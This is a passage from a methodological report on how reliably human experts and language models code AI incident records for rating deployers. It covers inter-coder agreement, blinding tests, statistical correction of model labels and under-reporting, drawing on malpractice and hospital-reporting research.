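Malpractice research shows how well trained experts can code files that are much fuller than those in an AI incident database. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. They had a day's training and a detailed manual, and each reviewed claims from an appropriate field, with surgeons, for example, reviewing surgery claims. They spent an average of 1.6 hours on each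 file. Second reviewers, who didn't know what the first had decided, reviewed about a tenth of the files again, producing 148 pairs of reviews.

Kappa was 0.78 for whether the patient had an injury and 0.63 for whether medical error had caused it. The judgement of error was much harder in some fields than in others:

| Type of claim | Kappa for error, all files | Kappa for error, without close calls |
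|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Medication | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Obstetrics | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Missed or delayed diagnosis | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| All | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The reviewers found error in 63% of the claims that involved injury. If both members of each pair found error at that rate, a kappa of 0.63 means that they disagreed on about one file in six. At the same rate, the kappa of 0.42 for diagnosis would mean that they disagreed on more than one file in four.

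These kappas are also uncertain. The overall kappa of 0.63 is based on 148 pairs of reviews, at least as many as many AI studies have, yet its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.74.

Reviewers rated their confidence that error had caused the injury from 1 to 6, with 3 and 4 meaning a close call on either side of even odds. For the last column, Studdert and colleagues recalculated kappa without the files that the first reviewer had rated as close calls. Agreement is higher without the hard cases, so the 0.80 doesn't describe the full set of claims. The main result barely changed, with the share of claims without error rising from 37% to 40%. A rater can do the same test if the codebook has a confidence field for each judgement. If a deployer moves from worst to average when the close calls are left out, its original position depends on the records coders were least sure about.

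Other malpractice reviewers have done worse. When Posner and colleagues (1996) had anaesthetists independently review 103 claims, kappa was 0.37.

Hall gives two scales for interpreting kappa. On Krippendorff's, 0.8 is good and anything from 0.67 to 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions, so 0.63 is too low even for those. On the more lenient scale, 0.63 falls within the range for "substantial" agreement (0.61 to 0.80). Neither scale accounts for how the codes will be used, so a more useful test is to calculate the rating separately from each coder's codes. If the order of the deployers changes, the coding isn't reliable enough to rank them, whatever the kappa.

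*Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (Localio et al., 1996) reports the largest and most discouraging of these tests. It compared 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 doctors, who read records from 51 New York hospitals and judged whether medical care had injured the patient. Most pairs (87%) had no extreme disagreement, but the 971 pairs that had one (12.9%) outnumbered the 757 (10%) in which both doctors found that care had caused an injury.

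Agreement was highest for wound infections and lowest for failures to diagnose or treat. Studdert's reviewers also had the most trouble with diagnosis. An omission is hard to judge because the reviewer must decide what a competent doctor would have noticed at the time. People who code AI incidents will probably have the same difficulty with chatbots. They can see a wrong drug dose in the transcript, but to judge whether a chatbot failed to recognise that a user was suicidal, they must decide when the signs became clear.

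Doctors tended to agree more as they gained experience with the reviews, but they still differed widely. After Localio and colleagues adjusted for the mix of records, individual doctors found at least slight evidence of injury from care at rates ranging from 9.9% to 43.7%.

A rater should assign each deployer's records to coders at random and compare how often each coder uses the severe codes. Giving each coder a few companies to follow would be faster, because coders work faster when they know a company's products. But if a strict coder reads all of one deployer's records and a lenient coder reads all of another's, the difference between the coders will look like a difference between the deployers. If the two coders differed as much as the most extreme of these doctors, identical records would produce a fourfold gap.

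Double coding a tenth of the records adds only about a tenth to the reviewing time, although time is the usual objection to it. At 1.6 hours a file, Studdert's first reviews took about 2,300 hours, and the second reviews added about 240. A rater with enough staff to code the records can also have a tenth of them checked.

### Many legal scholars skip the test

Researchers who code court decisions often publish without knowing whether anyone else would code the cases the same way. *Methodological Accountability in Systematic Case Law Analysis*, by Verbruggen and Wijntjens, reports that Hall and his colleague Ronald Wright surveyed 134 case-coding projects in 2008 and found that about 60% had used a coding scheme. A second coder can test little in a study that has no written categories.

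Verbruggen and Wijntjens examined 105 Dutch studies published between 2016 and 2023. Of these, 57 used a coding scheme and 27 let readers see it. Only 15 measured reliability, and 6 of those explained how. They blame a lack of explicit quality standards in legal research and the short word limits of Dutch journals. A commercial rater has room to publish its reliability figures, but no journal editor will ask for them.

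Professional indexers can code more reliably than this record suggests. Shepard's Citations is an index that lists the later decisions discussing a given court decision and labels how each one treated it, for example as followed or overruled. Lawyers and political scientists had relied on these labels without knowing how consistent they were. Spriggs and Hansford (2000) tested them in *Measuring legal change* and found them "quite reliable", though reliability differed notably between labels. Someone using a single label therefore needs the reliability figure for that label, just as someone rating deployers needs the figure for severe harm.

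Researchers sometimes keep using a field after finding it unreliable. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* had excellent agreement on arguments from case law, with an alpha of at least 0.94, but kept three types of argument on which agreement was low. One reason it gave was that research on legal language does not usually drop unreliable labels. That may be acceptable in a study of how judges reason over many decisions, but it would be a poor reason for lowering a named company's grade. Hall's options are to retrain the coders, revise the categories, drop the data or use it with caveats. Caveats work poorly for grades, because buyers will see the grade but not the footnote.

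### Agreement on AI incidents

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) probably contains the best published test of coder agreement on AI incidents so far. The team coded 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of which came from the OECD's monitor. After a pilot, two team members coded the incidents independently and resolved their differences by discussion. They calculated agreement on a random 150 incidents before any discussion.

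| Field | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.73 |
| Failure mode | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.67 |
| Worst-case flag, for harm that reports couldn't confirm | Cohen's kappa | 0.58 |

Jiao and colleagues are candid about these results, treating all findings about failure modes as provisional and the worst-case flags as only indicative. Their procedure is sound, but they report one agreement figure for harm categories even though each incident has two categories, one for harm to the child and one for wider harm to the population.

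The coders had most trouble telling violations of social norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. Norm violations are the paper's largest failure mode, with 398 incidents, and breaches of regulation account for another 227. Together they make up nearly half the database, so drawing the line between them slightly differently could change the ranking of failure modes.

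It is safer to conclude that failures in how organisations deploy and govern AI outnumber failures of the model itself, by 779 incidents to 196. Both categories belong to the first group, so moving incidents across the disputed boundary between them doesn't change either total.

This study can't support a rating because its coders didn't record who deployed or provided the systems. Coders elsewhere have agreed fairly well on who the deployer was. Coders agreed much less well on severity in the MIT tracker's pilot, but the pilot covered only ten incidents, so this is weak evidence.

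CSET's annotators classified incidents in pairs, so CSET could add a great deal to this evidence. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* describes the procedure but gives no agreement figures. The page's title suggests that the database stores each annotator's codes separately. If both annotators' codes from before the peer review were kept, anyone with access could calculate kappa for every field.

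CSET's form also lets annotators answer "maybe" to many questions, such as whether the AI system's behaviour can be directly linked to the harm. This is a simple version of Studdert's confidence scale, and it means annotators don't have to guess. But agreement on "maybe" doesn't establish what happened. If two annotators both answer "maybe" for 40 of 100 records, a rater should report their agreement on the other 60 separately.

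### Agreeing on the wrong answer

High agreement shows that coders apply the rules in the same way, but the rules may still be wrong. If a codebook defines the deployer as the company in the headline, two coders can reach a kappa of 1.0 and both name the wrong organisation. Coders who give each case one main issue, as the US Supreme Court database does, could also agree perfectly and still omit the issues that Shapiro found missing.

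Agreement between coders doesn't measure their accuracy. Coders trained by the same person can adopt that person's mistakes, which raises agreement, and two coders who read the same inaccurate news story will tend to make the same error. To measure accuracy, a rater needs to compare the coders' work with a reference sample, a random subset of records that experts code with extra care, ideally from court documents or other sources that the ordinary coders didn't see.

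Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) showed in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* that experts, too, can share a bias. They took 21 anaesthesia cases and wrote a second version of each, changing only the patient's injury from mild and temporary to severe and permanent, or the reverse. They then asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care. The reviewers were about 30% more likely to call it substandard when the injury was severe.

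Ordinary agreement testing wouldn't have revealed this effect, because two anaesthetists who both read the severe version might well agree that the care was poor. The size of the effect probably varies by field. The cases were short summaries from one specialty, and the outcome probably affects judgments less where the conduct was plainly right or wrong.

The same bias could have affected Studdert's study. The claim files showed whether the insurer had paid, and the researchers could not remove this information, so they told reviewers to ignore it. Insurers had paid 19% of the claims in which reviewers saw little or no evidence of error and 84% of those in which they were virtually certain of it. Studdert and colleagues infer that the legal system mostly pays the right people. They may be right, but some reviewers may also have been more likely to see an error when they knew the insurer had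 paid.

A related problem is confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already expects. Harvey and Woodruff reported evidence of it in the Supreme Court database that Shapiro recoded, where coders' expectations can influence which issue they choose as a case's main one.

After reading three stories about one chatbot company's failures, an AI incident coder may interpret an ambiguous fourth as another failure, but not interpret an equally ambiguous story about an unfamiliar company that way. This is partly reasonable, because a company's history is evidence of what probably happened. But the rater will count the records to establish that history, so if the coder also uses it to decide individual records, it is counted twice.

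Bias matters most when it affects deployers unequally. If coders exaggerate every deployer's failures to the same degree, deployers can still be compared. Outcome bias will be unequal if one deployer's chatbot serves hospital patients and another's tracks parcels, since similar mistakes will have worse consequences in the hospital. Bias from knowing deployers' names will also be unequal, because coders have opinions about famous companies but not obscure ones.

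### Hiding the outcome or the name

A rater can test for these biases by hiding information from some coders and comparing their codes with those of coders who saw everything.

To test whether a deployer's name affects coding, someone outside the coding team prepares a second version of 100 records, replacing the names of the company and its products with a neutral label. Two coders then each code all 100 records. For 50 randomly chosen records, coder 1 sees the real names and coder 2 sees the neutral version. For the other 50, they swap. Because each coder works on both versions, a generally strict coder won't distort the result.

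Suppose two coders rate the severity of the same 100 incident records, with only one of them shown the deployer's name on each record, and they disagree on 28. The coder who saw the name chose the more severe code in 20 of these, and the other coder did in 8. If the name made no difference, the expected split would be 14 and 14, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The rater should then check which names produced the effect. If it comes almost entirely from one well-known company, that company's records need recoding with the name hidden.

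An ordinary agreement test would have shown 72% agreement and no sign of where the disagreements came from.

The same design works for outcomes, but only for fields that coders can fill in without knowing the outcome. They can judge whether a clinic had someone check an AI system's notes without knowing whether the patient died, but they need to know about an injury to rate its severity. The simplest arrangement has two stages. Coders first read what the system did and what safeguards the deployer had, and enter codes they can't change later. Then they read what happened to the people involved and code the harm.

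Caplan's method of swapping outcomes is a stronger test because both groups of coders read a complete story. A tester could take a record in which a chatbot gave a wrong drug dose and the patient recovered, and write a second version in which the patient died. These invented records must stay out of the database.

Coders can recognize a company even after its name is removed. Some details reveal the company, such as a billionaire launching a chatbot on his own social network, and professional coders will already know the famous incidents. The tester should ask coders to guess the company after each record. If they guess correctly most of the time, the test can't show that they are unbiased, and the tester should rely on less famous incidents. Editing can also remove facts that coders need, such as whether the product was for children, so the tester should check that each neutral version still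 contains the evidence for every field in the test.

Outcomes can be evidence about what the deployer did, which is a reason not to hide them from coders. If a hundred users suffered the same harm over two months, the deployer probably missed warnings, and a coder who doesn't know about those warnings may judge its monitoring too leniently. Coders should therefore see the dated warnings that the deployer received, but not how badly the affected users fared. They can then judge the deployer on what it knew when it still had time to act.

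## Coding with language models and correcting their errors

One person coding 9,000 incidents at 15 minutes each would need more than a year, and would have to start again whenever the codebook changed. The largest collections of coded AI incidents therefore rely on language models. A model needs the same checks as a human coder, but it can also repeat one mistake across thousands of records. A rater can measure and correct such a mistake because it is regular, but it is dangerous if nobody looks for it.

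### The MIT tracker's two calls

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the MIT AI Incident Tracker sends each incident to a model twice. In the first call, the model reads the raw reports, writes a summary, lists the harms and assigns the risk and cause categories. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list of harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong ratings.

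An article that calls a chatbot's advice "horrifying" can then no longer raise the severity rating directly. But the second call can't take into account anything the first leaves out, such as a hospital stay.

In 2025, Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. According to its *Harm Taxonomy*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker now rates 13 types of harm on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, so a two-point difference on that scale could move an incident from the lowest level to the middle one.

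The tracker's June 2026 pilot compared eight models with two experts on ten incidents. The experts first rated the incidents separately, agreeing poorly on severity (0.31, as described earlier), and then settled on consensus labels. Several models matched the consensus at least as well as the experts had matched each other, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative concluded that the models were about as accurate as humans.

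This comparison favours the models. Two experts who discuss a case will catch some of each other's mistakes, so a third expert would probably also have agreed with their consensus more than they first agreed with each other. A fairer test would compare the model with each expert's original ratings.

The pilot also tested its instructions on the same ten incidents used to revise them. Four of the eight models did worse than chance at assigning risk levels under the EU AI Act, so the researchers revised the instructions until the best model reached the human level. They plan a larger study and will hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents to check later versions.

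Consistency also varied between the models. Over three runs on the same incident, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time.

### 9,001 incidents and two Claude models

The Disclosure–Incident Securities Corpus (DISC) is a larger and stricter example. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, built it to find out whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems cause. They took records from the AIID, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor, and used models to code them in several steps:

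1. A model screened the OECD's events and dropped those without actual harm or without an AI system that contributed to it.
2. Software grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and a model decided which of them described the same incident. This left 9,001 incidents.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 read all the records and articles on each incident and coded it by a codebook written in advance.
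4. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a fixed 10% of the incidents, and people resolved the disagreements.

The model in the second step had to keep records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same incident, because a duplicate does less damage than a lost incident. That rule is sensible for research on disclosure, but in a rating the leftover duplicates would count against deployers with a lot of press coverage, whose incidents produce the most records to merge.

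The codebook's best rule is that the model must support every label with a passage copied exactly from the documents. If software can't find the passage there, the label is void. The model must also answer "unknown" when no passage supports a value, and may not use outside knowledge. It must check the databases' own labels rather than copy them. For instance, in April 2026 hackers got Meta's support chatbot to reset Instagram passwords. The AIID lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, but DISC lists only Meta.

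The quotation rule catches invented evidence but not bad inferences, such as the one Axis's tracker drew about the Nebraska brief.

Allmendinger and colleagues report these levels of agreement (kappa), with ranges over three runs for the two models:

| Comparison | Field | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and a person, 100 incidents | All labels together | 0.92 |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Risk type | 0.88–0.90 |
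| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Provider | 0.86–0.92 |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Who was harmed | 0.76–0.83 |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Where the harm arose | 0.73–0.80 |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Deployer | 0.66–0.84 |

The agreement of 0.92 is excellent, but it is between two models rather than two people, and it pools all the labels. The deployer field, on which a rating depends most, has the lowest agreement and the widest range.

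DISC's main findings don't depend on that much precision. Of the 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a company with US securities filings before and after the event. The companies reported only 33 of these incidents (1.7%) in their filings. Even if the models had missed half of the reported incidents, the share would be about 3.5%. The figure covers securities filings alone, so an incident that a company described only on its blog would count as unreported.

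### When two models agree

Two coders who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time will agree on 82% of records if their mistakes are independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on every record and still be wrong on 10%. High agreement is therefore evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the coders' mistakes are independent.

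Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined test questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of these questions, and two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so more than 99% of the time. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

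Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 come from the same company and presumably share much of their training, so their agreement mainly shows that the codebook is clear enough for two similar models to apply it the same way. The comparison with the 100 incidents coded by a person is better evidence that the codes are right.

Using models from different developers does not reliably prevent coding errors. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) used models from three developers to sort 6,639 incidents, mostly software vulnerabilities, into 20 security risks. When people checked the results, 93% of the records in the best categories belonged there, compared with only 13% in the worst category, which covers attacks on the databases that supply models with documents.

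### What a model already knows about a company

A language model was probably trained on thousands of articles about Tesla or OpenAI and none about a regional clinic's software. Telling the model to ignore outside knowledge may reduce the effect of a company's reputation on its coding, but giving the instruction doesn't confirm that it worked.

The name-hiding test for human coders is much easier to run with a model, because nothing carries over from coding the first version to coding the second. A rater can run every record with the deployer's real name, a neutral label and a rival's name. If a record's severity code changes with the name, the name has affected the coding. Like a human coder, a model may still identify a famous case from its details.

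Raters should also check whether a model codes its own developer's incidents differently from those of other companies, as when a Claude model codes Anthropic's incidents or a GPT model codes OpenAI's. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested for this kind of bias in a model that judged the output of four others, one of them from its own developer. Its net error was almost the same for that model (−0.041) as for the other three (−0.039). This offers only limited reassurance about incident coding, because the task was to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue, which leaves little room for favouritism.

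### Correcting a share with a reference sample

A model's overall accuracy is not enough to correct the counts it produces. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to code the responses to 1,060 AIAAIC incidents and compared its coding with human coding on 200 of them. The model was 87% accurate on the type of response and 79% on who was involved. These figures don't show whether it overcounted or undercounted a given type of response.

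For that, a rater needs two numbers from the reference sample. Sensitivity is the share of truly severe records that the model marks as severe, and specificity is the share of the other records that it correctly clears. The observed share of severe records then has two parts, the severe records that the model finds and the others that it wrongly flags:

**observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)**

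Solving for the true share, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

**true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a model correctly labels 85% of severe records and 95% of the rest, and it labels 20% of a database as severe. The true share is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1), or 18.75%. In a database of 1,600 records, 300 are severe. The model labels 255 of them as severe and wrongly labels 65 of the other 1,300 as severe, for a total of 320, or 20% of the database.

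The model missed 45 records and wrongly flagged 65, so its total is only 20 too high even though it got 110 records wrong. The correction fixes the total but does not identify which records are wrong, so a person still needs to read any record that a company disputes.

The corrected share is only as accurate as the two error rates. The true share is 15.6% if specificity is really 92%, and 21.7% if it is 98%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval for the corrected share along with the formula.

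The formula can fail when harm is rare or the reference sample is tiny. In the catalogue study, one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four shares corrected with it fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model flagged no faults in a batch of AI agents' conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula can't turn an observed share of zero into a positive number, so if a model marks none of a deployer's records as severe, people need to read a sample before the rater reports zero.

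The formula also cannot restore a category that the model never uses. The classifier behind Lambros and Wilson's ranking put every incident into one of the 20 risks, though about 38% of the human-checked records belonged to none of them. A reference sample must also include records that the model screened out, so that the rater can find out which ones the model wrongly rejected.

The experts should code before they see the model's answer. Lambros and Wilson's reviewer judged each record from its text, then looked at the models' votes and made a final decision. In the catalogue study, the labelling form showed the model's answer, which probably made the model look more accurate than it was.

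### The same harm, two different scores

A model's error rates may differ between deployers. Suppose that, for each of two deployers, 10% of records are truly severe and the model correctly labels 85% of those as severe. It correctly labels 98% of the first deployer's other records as not severe but only 90% of the second's, perhaps because the second runs hospital chatbots and even its harmless incidents mention illness and patients.

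| | First deployer | Second deployer |
|---|---|---|
| True share of severe records | 10% | 10% |
| Specificity | 98% | 90% |
| Share the model reports | 10.3% | 17.5% |
| Corrected with the average specificity, 94% | 5.4% | 14.6% |
| Corrected with each deployer's own specificity | 10% | 10% |

The second deployer appears 70% worse than the first, although the two are identical. Correcting both with the average error rate widens the gap, making the second appear 2.7 times as bad. A rater who validated the model once on a general sample and applied the same correction to every deployer would publish this result believing it was correct.

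*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why this happens. The formula divides by J, a measure of the coder's quality equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This also divides any mismatch between the shared error rates and a deployer's own, so the same mismatch distorts the result more when the coder is worse. In one of Fiedler's tests, a model marked two other models' answers to biology questions, and J was 0.38 for one set of answers and 0.09 for the other. With shared error rates, a comparison in biology found, with high confidence, that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

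Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and checking whether the difference between the estimates could be zero. A small sample will often miss a real difference, so passing this check is a minimum requirement. For a rating that names companies, using each deployer's own error rates is safer whenever there are enough records to estimate them.

### Adding back the average error

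Two newer methods avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) takes the model's average over all records and subtracts its average error, measured on the records that experts have also coded. Suppose the model marks 20% of all records as severe. In a random reference sample of 200, the model marks 21% as severe and the experts mark 19%. The model's rate is 2 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole database is 18%.

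*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that depends on how good the model's labels are. A weight of one gives the 18% above, and a weight of zero gives the experts' 19%, without using the model's labels. A useless model therefore does little damage to the estimate, provided the experts' sample is random.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) applies the same idea to regressions, such as one that tests whether hospital chatbots cause more severe harm after allowing for system age. In its method, design-based supervised learning, experts code records chosen with known probabilities. If a record had a one-in-eight chance of being chosen and the experts find severe harm that the model missed, the correction counts that miss eight times to represent similar records that nobody checked.

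The probabilities only have to be known, not equal, so experts can spend more time on difficult records. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses the model's stated confidence to choose those records. The method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* assumes that all the documents exist at the start, but an incident database keeps receiving new records. A rater who repeatedly checks them and stops once a difference looks significant will find too many false differences. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid under continuous checking.

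All of these methods treat the experts as correct. If two experts agree on severity as poorly as those in the MIT pilot did, the corrected results will reflect one panel's opinion.

### How often model labels change the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much these errors affect research conclusions. They used 18 models to repeat 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies and tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that one party's manifestos take more right-wing positions than another's. They then compared the conclusions from the models' labels with those from the original human labels.

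The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models did so for half. The most common error was missing a real difference. Errors were most frequent for results near the threshold of statistical significance, where the rate approached 70%. Models have improved a great deal since, so 31% is probably too high for today's best. But a model's accuracy on a task explained only 8% of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, and comparisons between deployers with a few dozen records each will often be near the threshold.

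Baumann and colleagues found that results were easy to manipulate deliberately. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the instructions, they could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed and reverse 68% of the real differences. A rater that sells services to the companies it rates could do the same, and nobody could tell from the published codes. Such a rater should therefore publish its choice of model and instructions before coding, along with any alternatives it has tried.

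Human labels gave the best protection against false differences. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30–40% for human and model labels mixed without correction. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method brought false positives down to the intended level, but they raised the rate of missed differences by as much as 60 percentage points. That trade-off is reasonable for published ratings, where a false positive could give a company a worse grade than it deserves. A regulator deciding which companies to inspect might accept more false positives to avoid missing real differences.

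### How many records the experts must code

A more precise rating requires a larger sample. The table gives the 95% margin of error for one deployer, assuming that 10% of its records are severe, the model again has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the deployer has many more records than are sampled.

| Records coded by experts, per deployer | Experts only | Experts and model, with the best weight |
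|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points | ±5.8 points |
| 100 | ±5.9 points | ±4.1 points |
| 200 | ±4.2 points | ±2.9 points |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | ±2.1 points |

With the model's labels, 200 expert-coded records are roughly as informative as 400 without them. A worse model reduces the experts' work less, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms that a model with uninformative labels doesn't reduce it at all.

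About 200 records per deployer is a sensible minimum. Even then, the difference between two deployers has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a rater couldn't reliably tell a share of 10% from one of 13%. A sample of 200 would contain only about 20 severe records, which is too few for a good estimate of sensitivity. Experts should code extra records that the model marked as severe, and the analysis should weight the records to correct for the uneven selection.

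Very few deployers have that many records. In DISC, five companies account for 76% of the 1,901 matched incidents, and the other 140 have about three each on average. For nearly every company, experts should code all the records and use the model to check their coding for possible mistakes. Statistical correction is useful for the few companies with many records, such as Alphabet, and for trends across a whole database.

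### When the model changes

A new version of a model is in effect a new coder, because its error rates can differ from the old version's. Suppose 10% of a deployer's records are severe in each of two years, and both versions correctly label 85% of these as severe. If the old version correctly labels 95% of the other records as not severe and the new one 98%, the reported share of severe records falls from 13% to 10.3%. The deployer appears to have improved by about a fifth only because the new version produces fewer false positives.

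Each code should be stored with the exact model version and instructions that produced it. Pipelines that always call the latest version, as Mylius's did in 2025, can change mid-year without anyone noticing. A rater should change model versions only between rating periods.

Before switching versions, the rater runs the new one on the same reference sample and re-estimates its error rates for each deployer with enough records. If the new version is better, the rater should use it to recode the whole database, including earlier years, because a trend that mixes versions can't be trusted. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to recode all the AIID's reports this way. The rater needs to keep the old codes, since it may be impossible to reproduce them if the developer withdraws the old model.

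A reference sample also becomes a less reliable test each time someone adjusts the instructions to fix errors on it. If the rater publishes the sample, later models may train on the answers. Part of it should therefore stay private and unused until the final check. Experts should also add newly coded incidents every year, because a model that codes last year's chatbot failures well may do badly on newer failures by agents.

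## Estimating what was never recorded

Correcting the codes in a database doesn't account for incidents that were never recorded. Missing incidents distort a comparison between deployers only when the share missing differs between them, and it usually does. In a fictitious example, deployer A has 12 records from 40 million conversations (0.30 per million), and deployer B has 5 from 10 million (0.50 per million). If the database captured a quarter of A's incidents and half of B's, the true rates are 1.2 per million for A and 1.0 for B, so A is the worse of the two.

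### Why some deployers' incidents surface more often

An incident is recorded only if someone notices the harm, connects it with an AI system and tells somebody outside the company, and the database then includes it. The probabilities of these steps multiply, so modest differences at each step can produce a large difference overall. If deployer B's incidents are 1.3 times as likely as deployer A's to get through each of the four steps, they are almost 2.9 times as likely to reach the database (1.3⁴).

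Victims' ability to recognise AI probably varies most. If 90% of a chatbot's victims can tell that AI was involved, but only 10% of a loan-scoring model's victims can, the chatbot's incidents are nine times as likely to be recorded, other things being equal.

The other steps depend on how closely the deployer monitors its systems, how open and famous it is, and how active the local press is. These factors can oppose each other, as when a famous company is secretive, so a rater can't tell from fame alone whether a deployer's incidents are over- or under-represented. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or widely spread harm.

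### How much harm hospitals miss

Hospitals provide the best evidence on differences in reporting, because researchers can read patients' medical records to find harm that nobody reported. The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) has done this twice for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans.

The first study was HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, published in 2012. It estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had captured 14% of the harm to patients discharged in October 2008. According to hospital administrators, staff didn't think another 61% of the harm events were reportable. The remaining 25% were events that staff commonly reported but hadn't in these cases.

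The latest study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), repeated the exercise for October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events. They had missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. They had definitely captured only 94 events (35%), not the half that the study's title could suggest. The improvement since 2012 is uncertain because the new study counted other surveillance systems as well as incident reports.

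For a rating, the differences between hospitals matter more than the average. Teaching hospitals missed 62% of harm events and other hospitals 46%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. At those rates, a non-teaching hospital would record 1.4 times as many events as a teaching hospital with the same amount of harm (54% of events against 38%). The inspector general's office suggested that teaching hospitals miss more because their care is more complex. Hospitals also had no common definition of harm, and an event that is reportable at one may not be at another.

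Hospitals underreported events even when the law required them to report. Of the 94 captured events, government rules required hospitals to report 15 to outside authorities, and they reported 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). Fifteen events are too few to estimate a precise reporting rate, but two of the ten unreported events contributed to patients' deaths. Some hospitals misread the criteria. In one case, staff believed a patient had arrived with an infection that in fact developed more than three days after admission. Organizations may make similar mistakes under new AI incident reporting laws, particularly in the laws' first years.

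### Reporting rates and openness in English hospitals

England has collected staff reports of patient safety incidents in a national system since 2003, and its hospital regulator has used reporting rates to assess hospitals. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, tested whether these rates say anything about safety. They analysed 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run English hospitals. For 2011, they compared each trust's reports per 100 admissions with other information about it:

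| Compared with the reporting rate | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate, adjusted for patients' risk | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Patients' rating of their care | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Negligence claims per bed | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Staff saw an incident in the last month | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Staff reported an incident in the last month | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | <0.01 |
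| Staff say the trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | 0.03 |

Trusts that encouraged reporting had clearly higher reporting rates, and those that punished people had lower rates. Rates weren't clearly higher in trusts where more staff had seen an incident. A rating based on these reports would therefore tend to score trusts that encourage reporting worse than those that punish people.

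The correlations with openness are weak, however. The largest, 0.26, accounts for only about 7% of the variation in reporting between trusts (0.26²). Adjusted death rates are also a poor measure of safety, since other research has found that they are only weakly related to avoidable deaths. The study therefore doesn't prove that reporting rates contain no information about safety.

Reports of actual harm may contain some information about hospital safety. Hospital trusts with more negligence claims per bed also had more of these reports, after adjustment for staffing and other factors. More harm may have led to both, or, as Howell and colleagues suggest, staff may take more care to report harm when they expect a claim. (The paper's abstract describes a significant link between more claims and fewer reports overall, but its tables show none.) Howell and colleagues conclude that "reporting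 rates should not be used to assess hospital safety", which is right for the total rate. Harm reports may be different, which is another reason to code near misses separately from harm in AI incident databases.

### More scans, more blood clots

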